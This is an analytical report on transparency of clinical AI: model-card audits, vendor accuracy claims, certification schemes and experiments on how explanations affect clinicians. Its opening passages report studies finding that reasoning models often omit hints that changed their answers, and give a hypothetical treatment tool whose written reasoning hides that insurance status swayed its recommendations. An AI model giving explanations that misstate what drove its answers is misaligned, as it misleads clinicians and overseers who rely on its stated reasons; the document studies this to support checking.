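Later models that reason at length before answering did better but were still unreliable. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and current ones may have different rates.

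In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Matton, Ness and colleagues tested language models' written explanations of their answers, including answers to medical questions. They used a second language model to change one fact about a patient at a time, and measured how much each change affected the answer. They then compared the facts that affected the answer with those the explanations presented as important. Some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

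A hospital or vendor could run a similar test on a treatment tool. Suppose the tool processes 500 patient records twice, with only the type of insurance changed. After allowing for the normal variation between identical runs, the recommendation changes in 30 cases, and the written reasoning mentions insurance in 3 of them. In the other 27, a doctor who read the reasoning carefully would find only medical reasons. A vendor could instead have another language model check the reasoning, but participants in the MHRA's workshop asked how anyone would know which model was right if the two disagreed, or whether both were wrong.

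Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful if a doctor treats it as an argument to check. If a tool recommends a drug because the patient's tumour has a certain mutation and a guideline supports the drug for that mutation, the doctor can look up both facts. The recommendation may be sound even if the model reached it some other way. Links to the exact line in the record and page of the guideline make these checks quick, and they would also help a developer meet the FDA's review condition. But checking the stated reasons cannot reveal influences that the model left out, such as the patient's insurance, so someone has to look for those before the tool goes into use.

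## How complete the documents are, and who checks them

A model card can help a hospital only if the vendor fills it in fully and honestly. Researchers have audited the public documents for more than a thousand medical AI products, usually by listing the facts a careful buyer would want and counting how many the vendor gave. They found large gaps, but they rarely tested whether the facts given were true, because that usually requires running the model on patients.

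### What Epic told hospitals about its models

Lu, Callahan and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models*, combined 15 reporting guidelines, including the original model card, Duke's Model Facts label and CONSORT-AI. Merging requests for the same information left 220 separate items. The guidelines overlapped little, with only 12 items appearing in ten or more of them and 77 appearing in just one.

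Four reviewers then read the documents that Epic supplied with 12 of its most widely used models in March 2021. They decided whether each item applied to the model and, if it did, whether Epic had reported it. A fifth person settled disagreements. The median document covered 39% of the items that applied, and the best covered 47%.

No vendor could reasonably report all 220 items, so which items are missing matters more than the percentage reported. All 12 documents gave an AUC and explained how to use the model. Only five gave the sensitivity, so a hospital could not learn from most of them what share of cases the model would catch. Only one gave the specificity. Four documents described an external validation, and four broke down performance by subgroup. None gave a confidence interval or a calibration plot.

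The reviewers were told to give Epic the benefit of the doubt. They credited a document with describing how to test the model in a new setting even if it only told hospitals to contact a support representative. The gaps were therefore probably somewhat larger than the reviewers found.

Epic filled some of the gaps after its data scientists discussed a preprint of the audit with the researchers. It added confidence intervals, its method for handling missing data and more detail about its algorithms. Although the audit had no legal force, it improved documents that hundreds of hospitals use. But it covered only one vendor, and its results are too old to describe Epic's current documents.

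### What buyers can learn about authorised devices

In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's published summaries for 691 devices. The summaries omitted the study design for 47% of the devices, the training sample size for more than half, and patients' demographics for 96%. Six devices had data from randomised trials, and three had data on patient outcomes.

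Other researchers scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 categories of information about how developers built and tested the devices. The average score was 3.3. Nearly half of the summaries did not report a clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by about 0.9 points after the FDA issued principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. The principles may have helped, but the kinds of devices on the market also changed in those years.

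All these scores describe what the FDA published, and its reviewers may have seen much more. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) say of their own results in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that a lack of public evidence does not prove that the FDA's oversight is weak. However, hospital committees cannot use any evidence that only the FDA is allowed to see.

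Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for trials of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and linked 34 of them to registered trials. Twelve of those had posted results, and only three had a main outcome that directly mattered to patients, such as death or serious illness. Most AI devices reach the American market because the maker shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which seldom requires such a trial.

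The count of three is probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly by following links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after the FDA published its summary. But even ten times as many would be only about 2% of devices. Some devices may not need an outcome trial, such as software that measures the size of a heart chamber as accurately as a technician does. The lack of a trial is much harder to excuse for software that changes which patients get treated.

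To sell a device in Europe, a manufacturer needs a CE mark, which requires clinical evidence, but that evidence is not public, so researchers count published papers instead. Van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 CE-marked radiology products. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the search for 173 products on sale in March 2023, and the share without peer-reviewed evidence had fallen to 34%. Among the 85 products in both reviews, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%, so vendors or their customers seem to produce evidence if a product stays on the market long enough.

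The quality of the evidence improved less. More than half of the newer papers measured the software's accuracy by itself. About a quarter examined whether it changed diagnoses, treatment, patients' health or costs, roughly the same share as before. Only 45% of the newer papers were independent of the vendor, and 16% followed patients forward in time instead of using old records. Antonissen and colleagues' search ended before two large studies of AI in breast screening were published, so the evidence is now better in at least that field.

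*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, published in 2024, scored 14 CE-marked products on how much their makers disclosed publicly about intended use, development, ethics, testing and deployment. The scores ranged from 6% to 61%. Every maker described the product's inputs and outputs. Five said where the training data came from, and three said when it was collected, which a hospital needs to know to judge whether its own patients and scanners are likely to differ from those in the data. The four products with no scientific publications had the lowest scores, so buyers apparently have to search journals for basic facts that the vendor could have put in the manual.

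### Complete documents can still be wrong

An auditor who counts completed fields gives a wrong number the same credit as a correct one. In Lu and colleagues' audit, Epic's sepsis document received credit for its AUC, although outside tests have found much lower values. A false figure can do more harm than a blank, because a buyer who sees a blank knows to ask about it.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 22 outside studies of Epic's models, with more than 2.3 million patients, and compared them with Epic's own results. Completeness audits do not include this comparison.

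| What the Epic model predicts | AUC according to Epic | Combined AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death within the coming months | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figure for deterioration holds up well, and the gap for readmission is small. The other three gaps are large enough to change a purchasing decision.

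The outside studies do not show that Epic reported its tests dishonestly. The company may have given accurate results from its own test sites, and the outside researchers often studied different patients. Two of the three studies of the model that predicts death covered only people with cancer, and found AUCs of 0.71 and 0.73. The third covered older adults in general and found 0.82, closer to Epic's 0.89. The sepsis model's AUC also depends heavily on whether testers count predictions made after doctors already suspect sepsis.

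Patel and colleagues suggest several other causes, including drift and models that fitted their training data too closely. They also mention that hospitals chose different warning thresholds, but the choice of threshold does not affect the AUC.

The outside results also differed from one another by much more than chance would explain. The readmission model had an AUC of 0.76 at one Duke hospital, higher than Epic's own figure, but only 0.51 among patients receiving intravenous antibiotics at home. No single number on a model card could be right for both groups. A vendor could give the range of results across test sites, which would be more honest and useful than an average.

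### Which hospitals test models themselves

In the American Hospital Association's annual software survey for 2023, about 65% of hospitals used predictive models in their health records, and 61% of those had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 44% of the hospitals using models had tested them for bias on their own data. These percentages seem to count only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, because about 80% had tested at least a few for accuracy.

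By 2024, 71% of hospitals with predictive models had tested all or most of them for accuracy and 57% for bias, with large differences among hospitals.

| Hospitals using predictive models, 2024 | Tested all or most for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Customers of the largest record software supplier | 80% | 64% |
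| Customers of other suppliers | 52% | 45% |

Hospitals with more money and staff test more, but they also use more models. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in systems used predictive models, compared with 37% of independent ones. Of every 100 hospitals in systems, about 65 used models and had tested most of them, while 21 used models but had not tested most of them. For independent hospitals, the figures were about 15 and 22. The share of hospitals using largely untested models was therefore about the same in both groups, but staff at a hospital in a system usually have colleagues nearby who know how to test them.

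The survey probably overstates how thoroughly hospitals test their models. Hospitals described their own practice, and a "test" could be anything from a full validation to a quick check of a few dozen records. According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, the chief information officer typically fills in the form. In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias. Small hospitals may also have too few cases for their tests to give precise results.

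The 2024 survey ended in September, a few months before developers had to supply the source attributes. Officials could therefore have used it as a baseline for later surveys before deciding that the attributes had not led hospitals to test more.

Hospitals have meanwhile adopted tools that are harder to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, and that 73% used AI scribes. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were about 8 percentage points less likely than similar hospitals to use predictive AI, but about as likely to use generative AI. Many hospitals that struggle to count the cases a sepsis model misses now also need to check thousands of AI-written notes for omitted medicines.

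### A public registry of model cards

CHAI's public registry could take over part of this work. It collects vendors' model cards in one place, where hospital committees can look them up by clinical area. CHAI announced it in March 2025 with Avanade, a consultancy founded by Accenture and Microsoft that supplies the registry's software. Duke was the first health system to join. Vendors can reach potential customers through the registry, and CHAI promised that anyone could access it.

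At the time, 36 organisations backed the cards: 12 health systems, 19 vendors and five other supporters. Neither Epic nor Oracle, two of the largest suppliers of hospital record software, was among them. Most hospitals that use predictive models get at least some from their record supplier, so a registry without those two companies would leave out many of the models hospitals use.

The vendor writes the card, and CHAI's announcement did not mention any check on its accuracy. Publishing it may discourage some false claims, because competitors and customers can read the card and complain, but it does little to discourage vague ones. A vendor could post the evasive sepsis card and appear in the registry beside a competitor that had admitted its model's faults.

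Software could catch much of the vagueness cheaply. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents a tool that searches for public documents about general-purpose AI models. Three language models then classify each topic as covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent, and the tool uses the majority rating. Scoring 50 AI models cost less than $3. CHAI could run a similar tool on each new card and return entries such as "continuous monitoring and regular updates" to the vendor, asking for thresholds and dates. But the tool would not catch a false AUC if the vendor explained it in enough detail.

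CHAI could look for false figures by checking a random sample of cards. Suppose the registry holds 200 cards and 20 contain a seriously wrong performance figure. If testers reran 20 randomly chosen models on data from new patients, they would have nearly a 90% chance of testing at least one model with a faulty card. Most of the faulty cards would go undetected, but every vendor would know that its figures might be tested next. Such tests need patient data, access to the models and money.

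### The laboratories that CHAI planned

CHAI's original plan would have provided all three. It proposed a national network of assurance laboratories, organisations with access to patient data that would test models for developers and hospitals. In October 2024 CHAI published draft rules for certifying these laboratories, based on ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. The laboratories would have examined the model itself, which no current certification programme does.

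CHAI's plan for laboratories depended partly on federal goodwill, which ended with the change of administration. In March 2025, CHAI still wrote of speeding up model development through "trusted, independent entities". Later that year, federal officials ruled out any government-backed role for CHAI, and Fierce Healthcare has since reported that it scrapped the laboratories.

Shared testing would probably have helped small hospitals most. If a thorough test of a sepsis model costs $40,000 per hospital and 300 hospitals use the model, testing it separately at each one would cost $12 million. A laboratory could test the model on data from 20 varied hospitals for $800,000, or about $2,700 for each of the 300. The other 280 hospitals would learn the likely range of performance but not their own result. They could use a short silent trial to check that their results were not far outside that range.

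Critics objected that the laboratories would have conflicts of interest. The organisations best equipped to run them are large hospital systems, and several of these build models themselves or own shares in companies that do. A laboratory might judge its partners' products too leniently or their competitors' products too harshly. If developers choose and pay the laboratory, it also has a reason to be lenient, because a developer that expects a poor result can choose another laboratory.

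CHAI responded by requiring laboratories to disclose any conflicts with the developers whose models they tested. Disclosure would help a reader who already suspected a problem, but it would leave the laboratory's incentives unchanged. CHAI could have gone further by assigning models to laboratories at random, paying for the tests from a common fund and publishing every result, including failures. But developers would have had less reason to volunteer for such a system, and CHAI could not require them to take part.

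### Certifying organisations instead of models

With the laboratories gone, outside checking in the United States has shifted from models to the organisations that make or use them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission and CHAI issued guidance on the responsible use of AI, which has seven parts:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing quality monitoring
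- voluntary, confidential reporting of safety problems
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

This guidance does not itself require hospitals to be inspected, but the Joint Commission's certification, which opened in June 2026, adds an inspection. According to *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), the certification recognises organisations that can demonstrate effective data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and safety evaluation, and staff training.

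Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey was the first to earn the certification, according to *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026), published in August. Its head of medical informatics said it had been refining its AI governance for years. This is unsurprising for the first hospital to qualify, but it makes the programme's effect hard to judge. If well-run hospitals apply first, they will have better results than the others even if certification changes nothing.

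URAC, an independent accreditor, accredits both developers and users of health care AI. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the first three organisations qualified in August 2026. None was a hospital. Guidehealth sells software for managing the health of groups of patients, SandsRx is a specialty pharmacy, and RediMinds is an AI consultancy that also uses AI in settling payment disputes. URAC examines how each organisation governs AI, manages risk, discloses information and monitors its tools in daily use.

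The review process prompted RediMinds to write a policy on employees' use of unapproved AI tools, limit what data they could enter into public language models, and disclose more about its own software. These precautions are useful, particularly for patients' privacy, but they don't make predictions more accurate.

| Scheme | What is examined | Against what | By whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
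| CHAI registry | Nothing, beyond what readers notice | CHAI's model card | Anyone who reads the card | Vendor's time |
| Assurance laboratories (dropped) | The model | Its results on independent patient data | A certified laboratory | Testing and access to data |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | The hospital | Seven areas of good practice | The hospital itself | Staff time |
| Joint Commission certification | The hospital or other care provider | Data management, risk, monitoring and training | The Joint Commission | Applicant's fee and staff time |
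| URAC accreditation | A developer or user of AI | Governance, risk management, transparency and monitoring | URAC | Applicant's fee and staff time |

A certified hospital can still buy a weak sepsis model. If its monitoring works, the hospital should eventually notice the weakness, as University of Michigan researchers did with Epic's model. Certification could therefore shorten the time patients are exposed to a bad tool, provided reviewers ask to see the monitoring results and how the hospital responded. If they check only that a monitoring policy exists, they would miss a hospital that never follows it.

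Certificates are also easy to misunderstand. A vendor accredited by URAC may be tempted to advertise its product as accredited, and a nurse who hears that the hospital has an AI certificate may assume that someone has checked the sepsis warnings. Accreditors could reduce this risk by requiring holders to state, wherever they display the certificate, that nobody has tested the accuracy of individual models.

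### The dispute over self-regulation

Critics of the consortia object first to who writes the rules, because sellers help decide what they must disclose and large hospitals help decide what counts as responsible use. CHAI replies that each company gets only one seat in a working group. That addresses the worry that a few large companies dominate, but sellers could still dominate as a group.

How complete a document appears can depend heavily on which questions a guideline asks. When Lu and colleagues compared the same 12 Epic documents with individual guidelines, the documents covered 74% of the relevant items on Duke's Model Facts label but only 18% of those in the ML Test Score, an engineers' checklist that deals mainly with testing and monitoring. The two lists have different purposes, and Duke wrote its label to inform clinicians rather than to favor Epic. But a group of vendors could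 make itself look transparent by asking mostly for information its members already publish.

CHAI's defenders can fairly reply that a standard is useless if nobody follows it, and that vendors know what information they can realistically supply. Elisabeth Garwood, a radiologist at UMass Memorial Health, said in CHAI's announcement that the card makes products easier to compare and gives readers from radiologists to lawyers the information they need. Garwood was speaking for a buyer, but one that had already agreed to support the card. It would be more persuasive if hospitals outside CHAI reported rejecting a product because of something on its card.

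Cost is a more serious problem for small hospitals. Much of the work of governing AI is the same whether a hospital has 25 beds or 1,000, because somebody has to list the tools, read the documents and review the monitoring. If that takes one employee at $150,000 a year, that is 0.5% of the budget of a hospital that spends $30 million, but only 0.005% for a system that spends $3 billion. If insurers or patients came to expect certification, small hospitals might have to choose between paying for it and giving up useful tools.

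The Joint Commission's leaders told Olsen they designed the certification to work for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics, and CHAI makes a similar claim for its playbooks. Flexible requirements lower the cost of complying, but they also make the certificate less informative, since a rural clinic and a teaching hospital could earn the same one after very different amounts of testing. Small hospitals would gain more from sharing staff and test results than from lighter paperwork, and the networks that already supply many of them with record software could organise this.

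Federal officials complain that CHAI acts like a regulator and that startups feel they have to join. But developers can use its model card without becoming members. Demetri Giannikopoulos, an executive at Aidoc, said in CHAI's announcement that a shared card reduces repeated work during procurement. A startup selling to 20 hospitals would find it easier to fill out one card than 20 different questionnaires. But CHAI chose whom to quote, and its announcement would not quote a startup that had not joined because of the cost or had lost a sale for lack of a card.

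The officials' criticism would be much stronger if the Joint Commission made its AI certification a condition of ordinary accreditation. Private groups with many vendors among their members would then help decide which hospitals Medicare pays. But the officials' own department has repealed the disclosure rule that would have given hospitals an alternative to private standards. A government that distrusts industry's rules could still pay for independent tests of a random sample of widely used models and publish the results, without prescribing what model cards must contain.

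## Whether documentation and explanations change clinicians' acceptance

A hospital can earn an AI certificate and file a complete model card for its sepsis model while its nurses ignore the model's warnings or follow them too readily. Standards writers hope that better documentation and explanations will help with both problems. Researchers have often tested how explanations affect clinicians, but they have studied documentation much less, and mostly by asking people for their opinions of it.

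### Five things that acceptance can mean

| Measure | How researchers collect it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | Clinicians rate their trust on a scale | Whether they act on it |
| Intention to use | Clinicians say whether they would use the tool | Whether they do so once they have it |
| Actual use | Software logs, or clinicians' own reports, show how often they use the tool | Whether the tool changes any decision |
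| Agreement with advice | Researchers compare decisions with the tool's advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Appropriate reliance | Researchers compare decisions with both the advice and the correct answer | Cases in which nobody knows the correct answer |

Clinicians' agreement with a model and their appropriate reliance on it can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Clinicians follow all 80 correct answers and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and they decide correctly in the 12 cases where they override the model. They agree with the model in 88 cases and make 92 correct decisions.

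The vendor then adds an explanation that makes the wrong answers more convincing, and clinicians follow 14 of them instead of 8. A different explanation might help clinicians notice errors and follow only 4.

| | Wrong answers followed | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 8 of 20 | 88 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Explanation that reassures | 14 of 20 | 94 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
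| Explanation that exposes errors | 4 of 20 | 84 of 100 | 96 of 100 |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that the reassuring explanation increased acceptance by six percentage points. A hospital that measured only agreement would choose that explanation over the better one, even though six more patients in every hundred would get a wrong decision than with no explanation.

A study can show whether explanations help people reject bad advice only if it includes wrong advice, and some studies do not. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) describes an experiment in which all the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that persuaded participants to follow it would have improved their accuracy.

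Few studies of AI-assisted medical decisions measure enough to explain their results. Only five measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together, according to the 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. A study that measures only performance can show that explanations failed, but not whether clinicians ignored them, misread them or trusted them too much.

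### What clinicians think of model cards

Most research on documentation consists of interviews. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) showed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts three documents about the same model: a general model card of the kind Google's researchers proposed, Duke's Model Facts label, and the TRIPOD-AI checklist for scientific papers. Participants liked the general card least and the first page of Duke's label most, but found none sufficient.

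The clinicians mainly wanted to know whether the patient in front of them resembled the patients in the training data. They wanted Duke's label to include the number of patients and the rules for including them, which it lacked. They also found the AUC hard to use. One clinician could work out what a performance measure meant but not whether the value was good. Duke's label could help such clinicians by showing the model's result next to that of current practice, for example the share of sepsis cases that nurses already catch without the model.

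Clinicians don't always ask for the most useful facts. One wanted to judge how good a model was by how many patients it was trained on, but a test on a few hundred local patients would be a much better measure. Developers should therefore give clinicians the facts they ask for, but put the test results first.

These interviews measured only opinion, and no participant used the documents to make a decision. All participants saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected their preferences, and the documents differed in layout as well as content. Several participants doubted that busy colleagues would read them. They expected clinicians to skip or forget disclaimers and to tire of pop-up warnings. These doubts give some support to the American officials who argued, when they proposed repealing the source attributes, that clinicians lack the time to read them.

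### Whether more information changes doctors' minds

Kim, Ryan and colleagues came closer to an experiment on documentation in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?* (2026). They surveyed 420 American family doctors and internists about MedAssist, an invented decision-support tool. Each doctor read a short case about a patient who might need either an antidepressant or a referral for an attention disorder. The survey software randomly varied how much information doctors received about the tool.

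The extra information did not significantly change doctors' confidence in their decisions, their view of whether MedAssist improved care, or their willingness to use it. Doctors who had already used AI or knew a lot about it were more positive about MedAssist's contribution, but they did not benefit more from the extra information. Doctors who like AI are more likely to seek it out, so these more positive views do not show that experience with AI creates acceptance.

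Kim and colleagues' experiment does not show that model cards are useless. Both groups received some information, so nobody used a completely undocumented tool. Only about 4% of the 10,000 doctors sampled took part, and they made decisions about a fictional patient. More importantly, the experiment varied the amount of information but not the quality of the tool. A good model card should make doctors more willing to use a strong model and less willing to use a weak one, and an experiment with a single tool cannot test for that.

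The null result is evidence against the idea that clinicians will accept AI more readily just because its developer discloses more. Kim's team had expected more information to raise doctors' confidence, as a slightly longer description had done for patients in their earlier study. They suggest that doctors already deal with so much information that a little more has no immediate effect.

### Labels for patients

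Patients may want different facts than clinicians do. In *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025) designed labels for two hypothetical heart tools, a smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat and a tool that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. The labels gave each tool's purpose, accuracy, limits and regulatory status, and stated whether the patient's own clinician recommended it. The researchers discussed the labels with 18 people who had received cardiology or primary care.

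One participant had worn a heart monitor for ten days and pressed a button whenever he felt an irregular beat. Nobody had told him that the device also detected irregular beats automatically, so he worried that missing one could be dangerous. A sentence on a label explaining this would have spared him the worry without changing his opinion of the device's accuracy.

Half of the participants said regulatory status affected their trust. They liked that the FDA had cleared the watch app and were wary of the surgical tool, which the label described as unauthorised. Some stopped considering the other facts once they had read about the clearance, even though many did not understand the type of clearance described. Relying on clearance alone is risky because clearance seldom requires a trial of patients' outcomes.

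Participants also valued their clinicians' recommendations and appreciated that the label disclosed what the developer didn't know. A few would have preferred a conversation to a label. Yoo and colleagues did not measure trust with a scale or test whether anyone would agree to use the tools. The two tools also differed in many ways besides their regulatory status, so the interviews cannot show how much trust the clearance itself created.

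### Who clinicians think has checked

Many clinicians do not see checking AI tools as their job. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland for a European project called CAIDX. They included clinicians, managers, lawyers, IT staff and developers. One radiologist assumed that "every icon that lands on my desktop has been checked" by someone responsible for it.

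It is understandable for doctors to assume that someone else has checked an AI tool, because they don't test the hospital's blood analysers either. The assumption becomes dangerous if the manufacturer expects the hospital to check the tool, the hospital relies on the manufacturer's certificate, and the doctor relies on both. Goerss and colleagues think that current certification is poorly suited to AI and that users are often responsible for checking quality themselves without knowing it. If they are right, a certificate or a completed model card could increase acceptance while making clinicians less careful.

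The interviewees still had questions for vendors about a tool's purpose, its advantage over the existing method, its accuracy, its training and test data, its limits, possible misuse, and the features behind each output. Most of these correspond to fields on CHAI's card. One urologist wanted a "More Information" button for results that seemed doubtful. The clinicians in Mingels's interviews also favoured a short summary with details on request, so that design is probably better than a ten-page document.

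CAIDX recorded opinions and accounts of past projects, not behaviour. Its formal analysis used only the 16 interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany, which partners elsewhere then compared with their own notes. The interviews point to a plausible danger but cannot establish how common it is.

### Explanations and stated trust

Explanations often lead clinicians to report more trust in a tool. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no clear effect in three, and had mixed effects in two.

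The count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies. One of the three studies that found no effect included only two physicians. In one of the five with a positive result, Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 Taiwanese doctors and found that those who considered AI results more understandable were more inclined to use AI. This association between two opinions does not show whether adding an explanation changes acceptance.

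In another study from the review, Naiseh and colleagues observed the danger described in the worked example above among 41 doctors and pharmacists deciding on chemotherapy prescriptions. Participants accepted the AI's recommendations more readily when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, some clinicians had skipped the explanations or used them only to confirm what they already thought.

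*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust scores by an average of 17.5%. The software also displayed a certainty level for each image. Trust should fall when certainty is low, but it averaged 6.95 when the software showed high certainty and 6.96 when it showed low certainty. Trust depended much more on whether the clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they did not. The clinicians seem to have judged the model mainly by comparing its diagnosis with their own opinion, which is least useful when their opinion is wrong.

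People can also rate an explanation highly but barely use it. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), radiology residents worked with AI that scored chest X-rays and provided a map explaining each score. They gave the map an average of 5 out of 7 for helping to build trust. But only one said they had mainly looked at the map. Most had looked at the score and the model's confidence in it.

Surveys that ask about explanations in general have the same weakness. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), 79% of 57 acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but they could have agreed without ever opening an explanation.

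Language models make stated trust an even less reliable goal, because developers can adjust how an explanation sounds. Bae, Zhang and colleagues tested a decision-support system that delivered explanations with empathy, and two critics objected that a sympathetic tone could make wrong advice harder to reject. In *Authors’ Reply* (2026), Bae and colleagues accepted the distinction between the trust people feel and the reliance the tool deserves, and acknowledged that they had not measured appropriate reliance. A vendor that tuned its explanations to maximise trust scores might end up with the reassuring explanation from the worked example.

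### Explanations and wrong advice

The best-known experiment on whether explanations protect clinicians from bad advice is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which used image models older than the current generation of AI. The study recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the patients' chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

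Each participant first assessed two patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three from one the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. Half of the participants also saw heat maps.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
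|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes heat maps that highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. These should have made the AI's bias easy to notice, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

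The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by eleven points, and the heat maps recovered only about two of them. The 95% confidence interval for the heat maps' effect ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit. But even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

Taken together, the averages for the two models somewhat favor explanations. If they held in practice, AI without heat maps would do more good than harm as long as the model behaved like the biased one in fewer than about 20% of cases. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is a reason to keep testing explanations.

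Other experiments mostly support Jabbour and colleagues' finding that people follow wrong advice. In the 2026 review of AI-assisted decisions, clinicians performed worse after incorrect advice in nine of the ten studies that examined this. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the AI suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Their confidence did not vary with whether the AI was right, so asking how sure they felt would not have identified the errors.

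### Do explanations add anything to the advice?

Clinicians who see an explanation also see the advice, so researchers have to separate the effects of the two. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that did this with 86 intensive care doctors, who prescribed fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, other doctors' doses, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a list of the inputs that mattered most.

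The AI suggestion alone shifted the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour, compared with 85 when it came with an explanation. The explanation therefore did not make the advice more influential, and the results for the blood pressure drug were similar. Doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who gave higher ratings were no more likely to follow the explained suggestions.

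Nobody knows the correct dose for these patients, so Nagendran and colleagues measured how much the AI influenced doctors, not whether doctors relied on it appropriately. A good explanation might sometimes persuade a doctor to reject the AI's dose, which would reduce the AI's measured influence. Still, doctors' ratings of the explanations didn't match their behaviour, which is a strong reason not to choose an explanation method by asking doctors which one they find useful.

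Newer reviews report a similar pattern for medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) rated only 8 of about 50 studies at low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with heat maps added. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps, about 7 more correct readings out of 875, was not statistically significant.

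Another of the eight studies had better results with counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the model to change its answer. They increased understanding, trust and satisfaction more than LIME did. But the 118 participants were not experts, and their satisfaction does not show that doctors would make better diagnoses.

The strongest recent counter-evidence is *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), which found that insulin dose suggestions alone helped clinicians little, but suggestions with explanations made their doses more accurate. This is plausible because a doctor can check an explanation based on recent glucose readings and meals against what is known about insulin, whereas a heat map over a lung image gives the doctor much less to check.

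The insulin researchers also tried to find out whether clinicians were reading the explanations. In ten cases, they secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling the inputs and their contributions. More researchers should do this, because if shuffled explanations work equally well, clinicians aren't learning anything from the real ones. But clinicians first decided without help, then saw the dose, and only then saw the explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from a third look at the same case.

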